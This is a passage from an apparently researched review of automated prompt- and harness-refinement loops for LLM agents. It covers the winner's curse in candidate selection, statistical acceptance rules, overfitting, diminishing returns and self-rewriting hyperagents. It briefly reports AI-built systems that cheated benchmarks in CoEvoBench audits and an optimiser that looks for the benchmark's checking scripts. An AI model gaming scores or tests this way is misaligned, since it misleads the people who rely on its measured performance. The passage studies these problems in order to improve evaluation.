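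The researchers compared this with GEPA and OpenEvolve, another prompt optimiser, on two sets of 50 tasks. The ARC-AGI-1 tasks are visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from examples, and the Polyglot tasks are programming exercises in six languages. All three methods used Claude Haiku 4.5, a 2025 model, and had similar dollar budgets.

| Method | ARC-AGI-1 | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
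| Knowledge base (average of three runs) | 86.7% | 68.0% |
| OpenEvolve | 54% | 46% |
| GEPA | 44% | 36% |

These scores don't measure the same thing. The knowledge-base agents had up to ten generations to solve each task, received notes about earlier attempts at that task, and stopped once they solved it. The prompt optimisers had to find a single prompt for all 50 tasks. An agent with a 20% chance of solving each task per attempt would solve 89% of them within ten attempts without learning anything. Wang and colleagues report no run with the same number of retries but no notes, so it is unclear how much the knowledge base contributed. GEPA also had little chance to improve, since its budget covered only 15 iterations on ARC-AGI-1 and 7 on Polyglot.

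A second experiment avoids the problem of retries. Wang and colleagues froze the knowledge base and gave it to agents working on 20 new tasks from each benchmark. They chose tasks that both Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini had failed in an earlier run, which is why the scores without notes are so low.

| Solver and test | No notes | Notes from GPT-5.4-mini | Notes from Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, ARC-AGI-1 | 23.3% | 43.3% | 38.3% |
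| Haiku 4.5, ARC-AGI-1 | 13.3% | 28.3% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Polyglot | 8.3% | 20.0% | 11.7% |
| Haiku 4.5, Polyglot | 3.3% | 11.7% | 11.7% |

Every combination improved on average over three runs, and notes written by one model helped the other. The largest gain was four puzzles out of 20, and most gains were three tasks or fewer. Seven of the 20 Polyglot tasks were exercises that the agents had already worked on in another programming language, so the ARC-AGI-1 results are better evidence that the notes contain general lessons. But the notes may not account for all of the ARC-AGI-1 gains, because an extra model call first turned the knowledge base into a short memo for each new puzzle, and the agents without notes did not get this extra call. Wang and colleagues did not test GEPA's or OpenEvolve's prompts on these new tasks, so the experiment does not show whether a knowledge base generalises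 better than an optimised prompt.

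## Why measured gains exceed real ones

When a loop keeps its highest-scoring rewrite, its score can rise through luck alone, as can S³Gym's main measure of improvement. Suppose four prompts would each get 60% of all tasks right, and chance affects each one's score independently on a selection set of 20 tasks. The highest of their four scores will average about 71%, although the prompt that earned it is no better than the others. This effect, known as the winner's curse, requires only noisy scores and a rule that picks the highest. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) models the effect and measures it in loops that rewrite prompts.

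### The size of the overstatement

In each round of their model, the loop compares several candidates with the incumbent, the text currently in use, on the same n tasks. Only tasks on which exactly one of the two texts succeeds affect the comparison. Let v be the variance of the difference per task. When the two texts are about equally good, v is close to the share of tasks on which they disagree, and it was roughly 0.03 to 0.2 in Hu and Tang's runs. Let s be the standard deviation of the candidates' true effects (a plain number, unrelated to the score s(c, x) above). Then:

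e = √(v / n)

σ² = s² + e²

h = s² / σ²

expected overstatement = (1 − h) × σ × k

Here e is the noise in each measured effect, σ is the standard deviation of the measured effects, and h is the share of their variance that comes from real differences. The factor k is the average number of standard deviations by which the best of several random draws exceeds their mean, about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for 16. The winner's measured lead over the average candidate is therefore σk, of which hσk is real. Animal breeders use the same arithmetic to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage their offspring will inherit.

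With four candidates, s = 2 percentage points and v = 0.05, the model gives these values in points:

| Selection tasks (n) | Noise (e) | Measured lead | Real lead | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.6 | 6.1 | 0.7 | 5.4 |
| 64 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 256 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 0.8 |

A larger selection set helps the loop pick a good candidate more often, so the winner's real gain is larger even though its measured gain is smaller.

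The simple formula assumes that each candidate's error is independent, but all candidates are compared with the same incumbent on the same tasks. If the incumbent scores low by chance, they all look better. This shared error doesn't affect which candidate wins, and it averages to zero on fresh tasks. In Hu and Tang's runs, it made up roughly half of the noise variance, which would reduce the 5.4 points above to about 3.6.

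Greedy acceptance has the opposite effect when most rewrites are harmful, because a harmful rewrite is accepted only if it scores higher by luck. With e = 5.6, a single rewrite that is truly 5.6 points worse than the incumbent still has a 16% chance of scoring higher. When it does, it appears 2.9 points better on average, an overstatement of 8.5 points.

### Loops that rewrite their own instructions

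Hu and Tang's main experiments used Qwen2.5 models from 2024, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, as both solver and proposer. They used three datasets: GSM8K; TREC, where the model sorts questions into 50 types; and Banking77, where it sorts bank customers' messages into 77. The starting prompts were single sentences such as "Classify the question." In each of 20 rounds, the proposer wrote four candidate prompts, and the loop scored them on the same selection set every time. Hu and Tang measured real accuracy on 600 held-out tasks.

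In exploratory runs, every rewrite was also scored on the held-out tasks. On TREC, 75% to 100% of the first rewrites improved on the starting sentence. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current prompt, depending on the model and task, and the average rewrite lowered the score by 0.2 to 13.5 points. The results changed little when the larger Qwen2.5-14B wrote the rewrites. Most edits in a typical later round are therefore harmful, but noise can make some of them look good.

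The researchers wrote down the hypotheses and design of their main study before running it. They ran greedy acceptance eight times in each of four settings (all figures in points):

| Model and task | Real gain, 16 selection tasks | Real gain, 256 | Final score too high by, 16 | Final score too high by, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
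| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

The final score on the selection set exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 selection tasks, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. On Banking77, the selection score rose by 12.5 points in the 16-task runs while held-out accuracy fell slightly. The larger set also produced clearly better prompts on TREC, but not on the other two benchmarks, where there was little real gain to find.

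Measured gains also exceeded real ones with a newer model. Hu and Tang gave Qwen3.5-4B a competent instruction to improve, which is closer to the situation of a developer with a decent prompt. Over eight runs with 16 selection tasks, the measured gains averaged 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but the real changes were −1.5 and +0.2. With 256 tasks, the measured gains were 6.0 and 3.6 points, and the real gains were 4.6 and 2.0.

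In the first round, the model predicted the average overstatement well. For rewrites accepted with 16 tasks, the measured gain exceeded the real gain by an average of 9.1 points, and the model, using estimates from separate pilot runs, predicted 9.0. Its predictions for individual settings were off by several points, so it is better for judging the size of the problem than for correcting a particular result.

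### Validation scores from GEPA and MIPROv2

Hu and Tang also ran GEPA and MIPROv2 five times per setting, with Qwen3.5-4B as the solver and Qwen3.8-27B as the proposer. GEPA had a budget of 1,000 attempts. The table shows the gain, in points, in each optimiser's own validation score and on the 600 held-out tasks.

| Optimiser and task | Measured gain, 16 validation tasks | Real gain, 16 | Measured gain, 256 | Real gain, 256 |
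|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

GEPA's real gain hardly depended on the size of the validation set. With 16 tasks it chose between prompts less reliably, but it could rewrite the prompt about ten times as often for the same budget. A longer search mainly widened the gap between measured and real gains, because the best score in a larger pool of prompts tends to owe more to luck. In new runs of 2,250 attempts with 16 tasks, GEPA's measured gain on TREC was 45.0 points and its real gain was 18.5. MIPROv2 chose from the same proposed instructions regardless of the validation set's size, so it benefited more from the accurate scores that a larger set provides.

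Agrawal and colleagues measured GEPA's published gains on separate test tasks, so these results do not undermine those gains. The results matter to a developer who judges progress by the validation score in the optimiser's log.

Gains also shrank on held-out data in other recent experiments, though by widely varying amounts. Across 17 optimised prompts in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), the average gain fell from 7.9 points in validation to 5.2 on test questions. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), the agent's score rose from 0.702 to 0.781 on 500 tasks about topics the optimiser had never seen, a solid gain but smaller than the one on the 24 validation tasks. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of checking clinical notes, gains of five to seven points on 20 cases did not appear on 47 held-out ones. One HotpotQA run in *Understanding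 When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) gained 15.6 points on the selection set but lost 3.2 on held-out questions.

A small set can also hide a real difference. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each got 16 of 24 development examples right but differed by 8.3 points on 120 held-out ones.

### When a lucky incumbent blocks improvement

Once a loop accepts a prompt that scored well by luck, every later candidate has to beat that inflated score. Suppose the incumbent's true accuracy is 70% but it scores 80% on the selection set. If a candidate's true accuracy and score are both 75%, the loop rejects it for scoring five points lower, even though it is actually five points more accurate. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in.

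Luck clearly inflated the incumbents' selection scores. In rounds 11 to 20 of the main study, these scores were too high by 13.6 points with 16 tasks, 7.2 with 64 and 1.7 with 256, after subtracting the starting prompt's own luck. There is also indirect evidence that this inflation made incumbents harder to beat. When the incumbent was an earlier accepted rewrite, newly accepted rewrites overstated their gains by 5.2 points with 16 tasks, compared with 9.7 under the model for fresh tasks.

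Hu and Tang did not establish how much real improvement this prevents. A rewrite often gives the same answers as the text it came from, so it may benefit from the same luck, in which case the bar is no higher for it. About 14% of late candidates scored higher than the incumbent on the held-out tasks, but by less than 1.8 points, which is within one standard error. The higher bar may help when most rewrites are harmful.

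Drawing new selection tasks every round would remove the incumbent's advantage. In the only setting tested (TREC with 64 tasks, three runs), the loop with new tasks accepted twice as many rewrites but produced a smaller real gain, 14.4 points compared with 21.3. The runs with new tasks also had fewer valid candidates per round, so the comparison is weak evidence in either direction.

### Do stricter acceptance rules help?

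If luck is the problem, demanding more evidence before accepting a rewrite seems an obvious remedy. The main study compared greedy acceptance with three stricter rules:

- McNemar's test looks only at tasks on which the two texts disagree, and accepts the candidate if it wins significantly more of them than it loses.
- Select-then-confirm picks the best candidate on half of the selection set and accepts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half.
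- A calibrated rule estimates from pilot runs how good rewrites usually are, adjusts each measured gain accordingly, and accepts the candidate if both the measured and the adjusted gain are positive.

These are the real gains after whole runs with 16 selection tasks, in points:

| Model and task | Greedy | McNemar | Select-then-confirm | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 6.3 | 15.8 | 12.4 |
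| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 1.8 | 7.6 | 11.5 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −2.3 | 0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.1 | −4.3 |

No rule reliably beat greedy acceptance. Averaged over the four settings, the calibrated rule ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance and select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points below, but neither difference was statistically significant. McNemar's test accepted almost no rewrites, which did no harm on Banking77 but missed most of the available gain on TREC.

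The calibrated rule had looked better in tests of single decisions on fresh tasks. With 16 tasks, the average greedy decision lowered accuracy by 0.47 points, and the calibrated rule did 0.77 points better than greedy, mainly by accepting fewer rewrites. In a whole run, though, rejecting a real improvement also means that later rounds start from a worse prompt. A current prompt that scored well by luck may also make greedy acceptance more cautious than it is on fresh tasks.

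#### PACE

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) reports much better results for a strict rule that treats each comparison as a series of bets. The software starts with one unit of money and bets half of its money on the candidate at every task where the two texts produce different outcomes. A win multiplies the money by 1.5 and a loss halves it. The software accepts the candidate if the money reaches 20 units, which takes eight wins without a loss or ten wins with one loss. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, even if the software checks after every task.

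In the experiments, small Qwen2.5 models improved prompts for GSM8K using 40 selection problems. One starting prompt contained a deliberately harmful instruction, so removing it produced a large gain. Over five runs per model, greedy acceptance kept about three rewrites per run, and 30% to 42% of them did not help on 120 separate problems. PACE kept only the correct rewrite. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, both rules gained 57 points. With the 3-billion model, PACE gained 74 points and greedy acceptance gained 54, but the greedy runs varied so much that the difference could be due to chance.

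In another experiment, no large gain was available and the solver answered with some randomness. Greedy acceptance kept 13 to 21 rewrites per run, while PACE kept almost none. Of the rewrites that greedy acceptance kept, 72% to 100% did not help, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points under it. Hu and Tang saw a similar loss in their exploratory runs, but it did not recur in the main study.

The two sets of results are compatible because a strict rule does well when the only real gain is very large or when there is none, whereas on TREC the loop had several moderate gains to find. When ZayxShawn planted a smaller gain of 18 points, greedy acceptance captured all of it and PACE captured 14 points. Small selection sets make a strict rule even more likely to miss such gains. With v = 0.05, two equally good texts get different results on about one task in 20, so 16 tasks will almost never produce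 eight wins. Hu and Tang tested the published version of PACE only on single decisions, so its effect on their whole runs is unknown.

PACE's 5% limit also applies to each candidate separately, so a run that tests 100 useless candidates could accept up to five of them on average. Picking the best of several candidates before testing invalidates the limit. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes a rule that spreads a single error allowance over the whole run, and *SAGE* (2026) proposes another statistical test for accepting edits. Stricter limits on false acceptances generally make it harder to accept edits that bring small gains. They make the most sense when the prompt is already good and a bad edit would do serious harm.

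### SIREN and the score of the winner

Researchers can also correct the search's reported results without changing the search itself. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose a method called SIREN in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*. After the search, SIREN freezes a shortlist of prompts and splits a new pool of tasks in half ten times. For each split, it uses the scores on one half to set each prompt's weight and the scores on the other half to measure performance. It then averages the results and calculates a confidence interval.

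The researchers tested SIREN on maths and law questions with 11 open models and two prompt search methods. The winning prompt's own score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points higher than their reference value. Using that score gave the wrong verdict on whether tuning had beaten the default prompt in 67 of 176 comparisons, compared with nine for SIREN.

These figures make SIREN look better than it is, because the reference uses SIREN's own weighting. That weighting is nearly equal, with a prompt at 35% accuracy getting only about 10% more weight than one at 25%. The reference is therefore close to the average of the shortlist, and a good winner should exceed it. Another method in the same study picked the single best prompt on one half and scored it on the other, again ten times. Its estimates were 0.7 to 0.9 points below the winner's own score, and that gap is probably closer to the effect of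 luck alone.

### Extra attempts at the same cost

Even a real gain may not justify the loop, because the same money could buy more attempts at each task. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) made this comparison on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out in a computer terminal. The loop it tested could rewrite the whole harness, not only the prompts. Each method had five attempts per task. The table shows the average success rate for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. Where tests were available, a task counted as solved if any of the five attempts passed.

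| Method | Without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, original harness | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five successive revisions of the solution | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Harness rewritten across all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Harness rewritten for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Trying again with the original harness did better than evolving one harness for all the tasks, whether or not tests were available. A better harness should also raise the success rate of a single attempt, but with tests available, that rate rose only from 67.6% to 69.7%.

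Extra attempts cost money on every new task, while a good harness can be reused. Wang and colleagues therefore evolved a harness on 45 tasks, chose the best version on ten others, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average success rate on those 34 was 63.2% with both the original and the evolved harness. Ten tasks are very few for choosing a version, and 34 are too few to rule out a gain of a few points, but the experiment gives no sign that the changes helped on new tasks. The researchers also suggest that most solvable Terminal-Bench tasks need little more than a basic prompt and access to the terminal.

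Rewriting did better in unfamiliar games with detailed feedback. On the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, where an agent must discover the rules by playing, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed harness, 59.3 when it could also update its memory, and 77.5 when it could change the whole harness. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 21.1, 25.9 and 38.2 in the same three setups. All versions had the same budget of 2,000 actions. The memory results are the most relevant to prompt rewriting, and updating memory raised both models' scores. But the agent adapted to each game separately, so the results don't show that notes from one game would help in another.

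How a loop divides its budget also matters. *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (Nguyen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter model's loop 64 attempts to improve four parts of its prompt for ALFWorld. With the rewritten prompt, the model succeeded on 65.7% of 134 held-out tasks, compared with 64.2% with the original, a difference well within what chance could produce. Rewriting only the part about checking and correcting actions raised success to 76.1% with 32 attempts and to 72.4% with 64. The researchers chose this part because it had done best of the four on the held-out tasks, so the winner's curse applies to the 76.1% as well.

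### What a sound test must report

Measuring a real gain requires, at minimum, scoring the starting text and the final text on the same held-out tasks and reporting the uncertainty of the difference. Hu and Tang found that scoring both texts on 64 unused tasks removed the average bias in the estimated gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. This check took 128 attempts, a tenth of what their loop used to score candidates with a 16-task selection set.

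An error of 5.7 points is still too large to confirm a small improvement. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain g at the usual 5% threshold, a test needs roughly this many held-out tasks:

m ≈ 7.8 × v / g²

With v = 0.1, detecting a gain of ten points takes about 80 tasks, five points takes 310, and two points takes nearly 2,000. In the invented invoice example, the final prompt got 36 of 50 held-out invoices right and the original got 29. If the new prompt fixed nine invoices and broke two, the 95% confidence interval for the 14-point gain runs from about 2 to 26 points.

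A report on a refinement loop should also cover several other points:

- How often the researchers used the held-out set. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* recommends scoring the starting prompt before the search begins, then using the held-out set once more for the final candidate. Choosing among several finalists on it would bring the winner's curse back.
- The size of the selection set and the number of candidates scored on it, since the likely overstatement depends on both.
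- The results of several complete runs, including the rewriting. Repeating only the final test misses the luck in the search, just as a few games per prompt left small effects unresolved in 2048 and Catan. For an agent that keeps notes, some runs should also shuffle the tasks, as Ye and colleagues did.
- A control in which nothing changes. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, tested the same untrained Qwen3-8B twice on 200 maths problems, with settings meant to give identical answers. Nine problems went from right to wrong and six from wrong to right, largely because the server processed requests in batches. Their study concerns weight training, but the same noise affects a comparison of two prompts.
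- The result of spending the same budget on extra attempts with the original text, counting the cost of the search as well as that of the final test.

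## Why repeated rounds stall or do harm

Even with enough selection tasks and a proper held-out test, a loop often stops improving the agent after a few rounds and sometimes makes it worse. Selection noise and harmful rewrites partly explain this. Researchers have proposed at least four other causes: the easiest gains come first, prompts fill up with lessons about particular tasks, a record of a failure can prompt the model to repeat it, and the measured score can rise while real performance falls.

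### The easiest gains come first

*CoEvoBench* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had five language models try to improve an agent that used Qwen3.5-9B-Base. Each had 24 hours, four GPUs and $100 for calls to a larger model. They could change the agent's weights as well as its harness, so this is not a test of prompt rewriting alone. The agent initially scored between 0% and 2.5% on five benchmarks. The most successful model, GPT-6 Astra, raised the weighted average from 1% to 31%.

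In 25 of the 28 improving runs that Xiao and colleagues analysed, the first rise in the score was also the largest. The first version typically provided about three quarters of the total gain.

These figures overstate what a single edit can achieve. The "first version" is the first one the developer scored on the selection set, possibly after many changes. GPT-6 Astra made an average of 28 harness edits per run. The agent also started from almost nothing. On one coding benchmark it could not follow the required action format, so fixing that alone could raise the score a lot. The first gain is likely to be smaller for someone who starts with a working prompt.

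New best scores become rarer over time even if the developer learns nothing. If versions arrive in random order, the second has a 50% chance of being the best so far, and the tenth has a 10% chance. Xiao and colleagues therefore compared the real runs with copies in which they had shuffled the order of the versions. In runs with at least five versions, versions from the first half of the feedback phase set new bests more often than in the shuffled copies. Later versions did no better than chance, although the developers had more results to learn from by then.

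#### Gains under a fixed maximum

A simpler explanation is that the score has a maximum. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) point out in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* that the total of all future gains can't exceed the distance to 100%, so the gains must eventually shrink. Suppose an agent fails 60% of its tasks and each round fixes 30% of the remaining failures. The first four rounds then gain 18, 12.6, 8.8 and 6.2 points, even though each fixes the same share of the failures that remain.

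The remaining failures are also usually harder. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues had two Claude models work on 55 software issues for four rounds each. Claude Sonnet's average gain fell from 15.6 points in the first revision to 6.8 in the second and 2.9 in the third. The weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 9.7, 3.6 and 3.3 points. The loop stopped working on a task once the task passed, and solved tasks counted as zero gain, so the later gains came from fewer and harder tasks. The experiment tested code revision, but the same problem affects prompt loops, so a flattening curve alone doesn't show that the proposer has become worse at finding improvements.

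#### Changing the approach

One possible remedy is to change what the loop edits. In the longest CoEvoBench run, GPT-6 Astra tried 16 versions and made only two improvements after its early gains. Both came from revising the harness and then retraining the model to suit it.

Such changes can also undo earlier progress. In one run, Astra's trained weights solved five more of the 51 selection tasks than the original weights. After Astra revised the harness, the trained weights solved four fewer than the original weights, and Astra had to retrain the model to restore the gain. A prompt loop probably faces a similar problem when it edits several prompts that depend on each other.

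Xiao and colleagues also think that strong developers are better at abandoning an approach that isn't working. On a set of terminal tasks, Astra gave up on training after one bad comparison, while Qwen3.8-max kept generating more data and training again. The two runs ended with nearly the same test score, so it isn't clear that Astra showed better judgement.

### Prompts fill up with lessons about particular tasks

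A refinement loop can keep raising an agent's score on tasks it has seen without making the agent more useful on new ones. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) tested this in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* by optimising an agent twice. They asked whether an optimiser that has improved an agent once can improve it again on a larger set of tasks without losing the first gains, which they call the "compounding question".

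They compared three optimisers, each starting from the same GPT-5.5 agent:

- GEPA could edit only the system prompt.
- Meta Harness used a coding agent to edit the harness code.
- RELAI-VCL could edit any part of the harness, and rejected every candidate that broke a task the agent could already do.

All three researchers work at RELAI, the company that developed RELAI-VCL and apparently sells it.

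In phase one, each optimiser had 200 attempts to improve the agent on 12 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. The researchers tested the resulting agents on those tasks and on ten new ones. In phase two, each optimiser had another 200 attempts, this time with all 22 tasks, and the researchers tested the agents on the same 22. Each agent tried every task twice, so the published percentages correspond to these numbers of successes:

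| Method | 12 tasks, after phase one | 22 tasks, after phase one | 10 new tasks only | 22 tasks, after phase two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 15 of 24 (62.5%) | 25 of 44 (56.8%) | 10 of 20 | 25 of 44 (56.8%) |
| GEPA | 17 of 24 (70.8%) | 24 of 44 (54.5%) | 7 of 20 | 32 of 44 (72.7%) |
| Meta Harness | 16 of 24 (66.7%) | 30 of 44 (68.2%) | 14 of 20 | 26 of 44 (59.1%) |
| RELAI-VCL | 19 of 24 (79.2%) | 32 of 44 (72.7%) | 13 of 20 | 34 of 44 (77.3%) |

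The figures for the ten new tasks come from subtracting the first column from the second.

The counts are too small to support Wang and colleagues' conclusions that GEPA overfitted to the first tasks, that Meta Harness stalled in phase two, and that only RELAI-VCL's gains compounded. GEPA fell below the original agent by a single trial on the 22 tasks. On the ten new tasks, where the standard error of a difference between two agents is about three trials, GEPA was three trials behind the original agent, and Meta Harness was one trial ahead of RELAI-VCL. RELAI-VCL's further gain in phase two was only two trials, on tasks it had just used for optimisation.

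GEPA's prompts are better evidence of overfitting than its scores. The system prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 after phase one and 195 after phase two. Much of the new text was lessons for named tasks. For a web server task, the prompt gave the likely location of a file called hello.html and described an error from an earlier attempt. In phase two, GEPA kept the lessons for three tasks and added lessons for two more, including the exact text that a checking program required. These details may help an agent retrying the same task, but they are mostly useless on other tasks and still take up space in the prompt.

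The choice of training tasks may be part of the cause. The tasks ranged from recovering a password to writing a file compressor, so they shared few facts that could be learned. Under GEPA's standard instruction, the proposer is supposed to collect domain-specific facts, which makes more sense when future tasks come from that domain.

Lessons specific to one set of tasks can still help an agent on new tasks, though they may help less than general lessons. In one experiment in *Meta-TTL*, GEPA optimised a proposer's instructions on three text adventure games, and the resulting instructions contained many facts and solutions from those games. On three unseen games, agents scored 0.198 with these instructions, 0.168 with the original ones, and 0.232 with the more general instructions from Meta-TTL's own method.

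The RELAI comparison also can't show which feature of an optimiser prevents overfitting. GEPA could only add text, while the others could change code. Meta Harness made the harness better at detecting when a command had finished, which is useful on almost any terminal task. RELAI-VCL added a step that looks for the benchmark's checking scripts before the agent finishes. This applies to many Terminal-Bench tasks but may not help in work without such scripts.

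### A record of a failure can prompt its repetition

An agent's transcript normally keeps each failed command and its error message so that the model can avoid the same mistake. In small models, this can have the opposite effect. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters on simulated office tools. For a failed tool call a, the measure was:

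G = log P(a before the failure) − log P(a after the failure is in the transcript)

If G is positive, the record makes the model less likely to write the same call again. G was negative for all six models, so the record made repetition more likely. It averaged about −1.03 per token, which multiplies the odds of each token by 2.8. When Gumaan compared four possible calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 6% to 54%. A model that always picks the most likely token would have repeated the call exactly in 19% of cases on average, compared with none before the failure. The rate ranged from 43% for the smallest model to zero for two of the larger ones.

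The effect came mostly from the presence of the failed call, not from a misunderstanding of the error message. When Gumaan replaced the error with a neutral acknowledgement, 83% of the effect remained. Making the error message more informative or adding an instruction not to repeat failed calls hardly changed the effect. Replacing the call with a short description of the failure removed 76% of it.

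Gumaan then had one of the models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, attempt 24 tasks under six conditions:

| What happens after a failed call | Tasks solved, of 24 | Failed calls that exactly repeated an earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| Call and error stay in the transcript | 10 | 31% |
| Same, with an instruction not to repeat calls | 14 | 24% |
| A description replaces the call | 8 | 16% |
| Software deletes the failed step | 8 | 80% |
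| Transcript stays, but software blocks exact repeats | 10 | 8% |
| Description and blocking together | 8 | 7% |

Deleting the failure from the context made repetition much worse. The model always picked the most likely token, so it made the same call when given the same context again. Random sampling would reduce this problem.

Blocking repeats and describing the failure both reduced repetition, but neither helped the model solve more tasks. Avoiding a failed call helps only if the model can find a better one. The instruction helped the model solve four more tasks but did not clearly reduce repetition.

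This experiment concerns the transcript of a single attempt, not notes that carry over between rounds. But a proposer's notes could have the same effect if they quote failed commands. Notes that describe the mistake and give the correct action are probably safer.

The effect may also be weak or absent in the larger models that most prompt loops use. Within the SmolLM2 family, it fell from 1.21 per token with 135 million parameters to 0.71 with 1.7 billion. If the trend across all six models continued, the effect would reach zero at about 38 billion parameters. That estimate ranges from 20 to 79 billion when one model at a time is left out, and Gumaan rightly doesn't treat it as a prediction.

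Notes can still hurt stronger models. *Meta-TTL* tested Gemini 3 Flash on three text adventures with several methods that revise the prompt or notes between attempts. The average score was 0.195 with an unchanged prompt, 0.173 with Reflexion, 0.181 with a memory of past attempts and 0.156 with TextGrad. Most of the loss came from one game. In separate tests of web browsing and customer service, Reflexion did better than the unchanged prompt. The experiment doesn't show whether copying past failures caused the loss.

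### The score can rise while real performance falls

A loop can also do harm when its measurements contain no noise and its lessons are not too specific. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove this with an agent whose test has a time limit. At first, the agent can do all n tasks, but too slowly to count. Each update makes one task fast and breaks another. After i updates, the agent does i tasks quickly and n − 2i slowly, and fails the other i:

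timed score = i

true score = i + (n − 2i) = n − i

The process can continue until i reaches n/2. With ten tasks, it looks like this:

| Updates | Fast successes | Slow successes | Failures | Timed score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

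Greedy acceptance keeps all five updates, although by the end the agent can do only half of its tasks. A larger selection set wouldn't reveal the problem, and neither would a held-out set with a similar mix of tasks and the same time limit. Moser and colleagues recommend periodically retesting the agent with a longer time limit, which in this example would reveal the loss after the first update.

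The proof shows that this kind of drift is possible but not that it is common, because Moser and colleagues chose the updates to produce it. A real proposer may often find edits that make an agent faster without breaking anything. If the user needs an answer within the time limit, the timed score may be the right one to maximise.

Prompt loops sometimes damage things the score doesn't measure, such as the output format in the JSON experiments described earlier. A limit on the number of actions could cause a similar problem by rewarding advice to give up early on long tasks. Cheating can also raise a score. When researchers audited each CoEvoBench run for cheating, only 53 of the 75 systems built from Qwen3.5-9B-Base had no integrity issue.

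Moser and colleagues also prove, more generally, that if a candidate can be any program, no automatic acceptance test that always finishes can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. The proof constructs a candidate that runs the test on itself and then does the opposite of what the test predicts. The result doesn't rule out good tests for narrower kinds of edits, and it doesn't apply to human review.

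### Can a better proposer delay the plateau?

If a loop stalls because the proposer stops finding useful edits, improving the proposer might keep it going. Several systems try this, but most change more than text.

#### Hyperagents

In *HYPERAGENTS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the proposer rewrite itself. A hyperagent is a program made up of a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which can edit the whole program, including its own instructions and code. The underlying language model stays fixed.

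After 100 rounds, the median test score over five runs rose from 0 to 0.710 for predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and from 0.060 to 0.372 for designing rewards for a simulated robot. When the meta agent couldn't change, the final scores were 0 and 0.213, respectively. Part of the gain in paper review came from fixing the output format, which had caused the original agent's answers to score zero.

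Hyperagents also became better at improving other agents. Zhang and colleagues applied the evolved hyperagents to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad maths problems. After 50 rounds with the meta agent held fixed, the new graders had a median accuracy of 0.630, compared with 0 for graders produced by the original meta agent. Transferring only the evolved meta agent worked almost as well as transferring the whole program, while transferring only the task agent gave a gain of 0.100.

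One reason may be that the evolved programs kept better records. In one run, paper-review accuracy fell from 61% to 52% after an edit that made the agent accept 94% of papers. The hyperagent recorded this as an over-correction and planned stricter criteria for the next version.

A longer experiment tested whether these advantages compound. After 200 rounds of maths grading, hyperagents that started from the earlier runs reached 0.640, compared with 0.610 for those that started from the original program. With five runs of each, the difference was not statistically significant. A better proposer gave a large head start, but there is little evidence that it raised the final score.

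#### MetaRSI

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose an even broader system, MetaRSI, in *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*. One part creates training data, another edits the harness, and a third changes the model's weights or architecture. A controller decides which part to use next and revises how each one proposes changes. A second controller can revise the first controller's policy.

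Tan and colleagues argue that combining these changes can solve a problem with growing prompts, which is that every addition takes up space each time the agent uses the prompt. The system can train a useful behaviour into the weights and then remove the text. But because this approach also changes the weights, its success would not show that a better proposer can keep a text-only loop improving.

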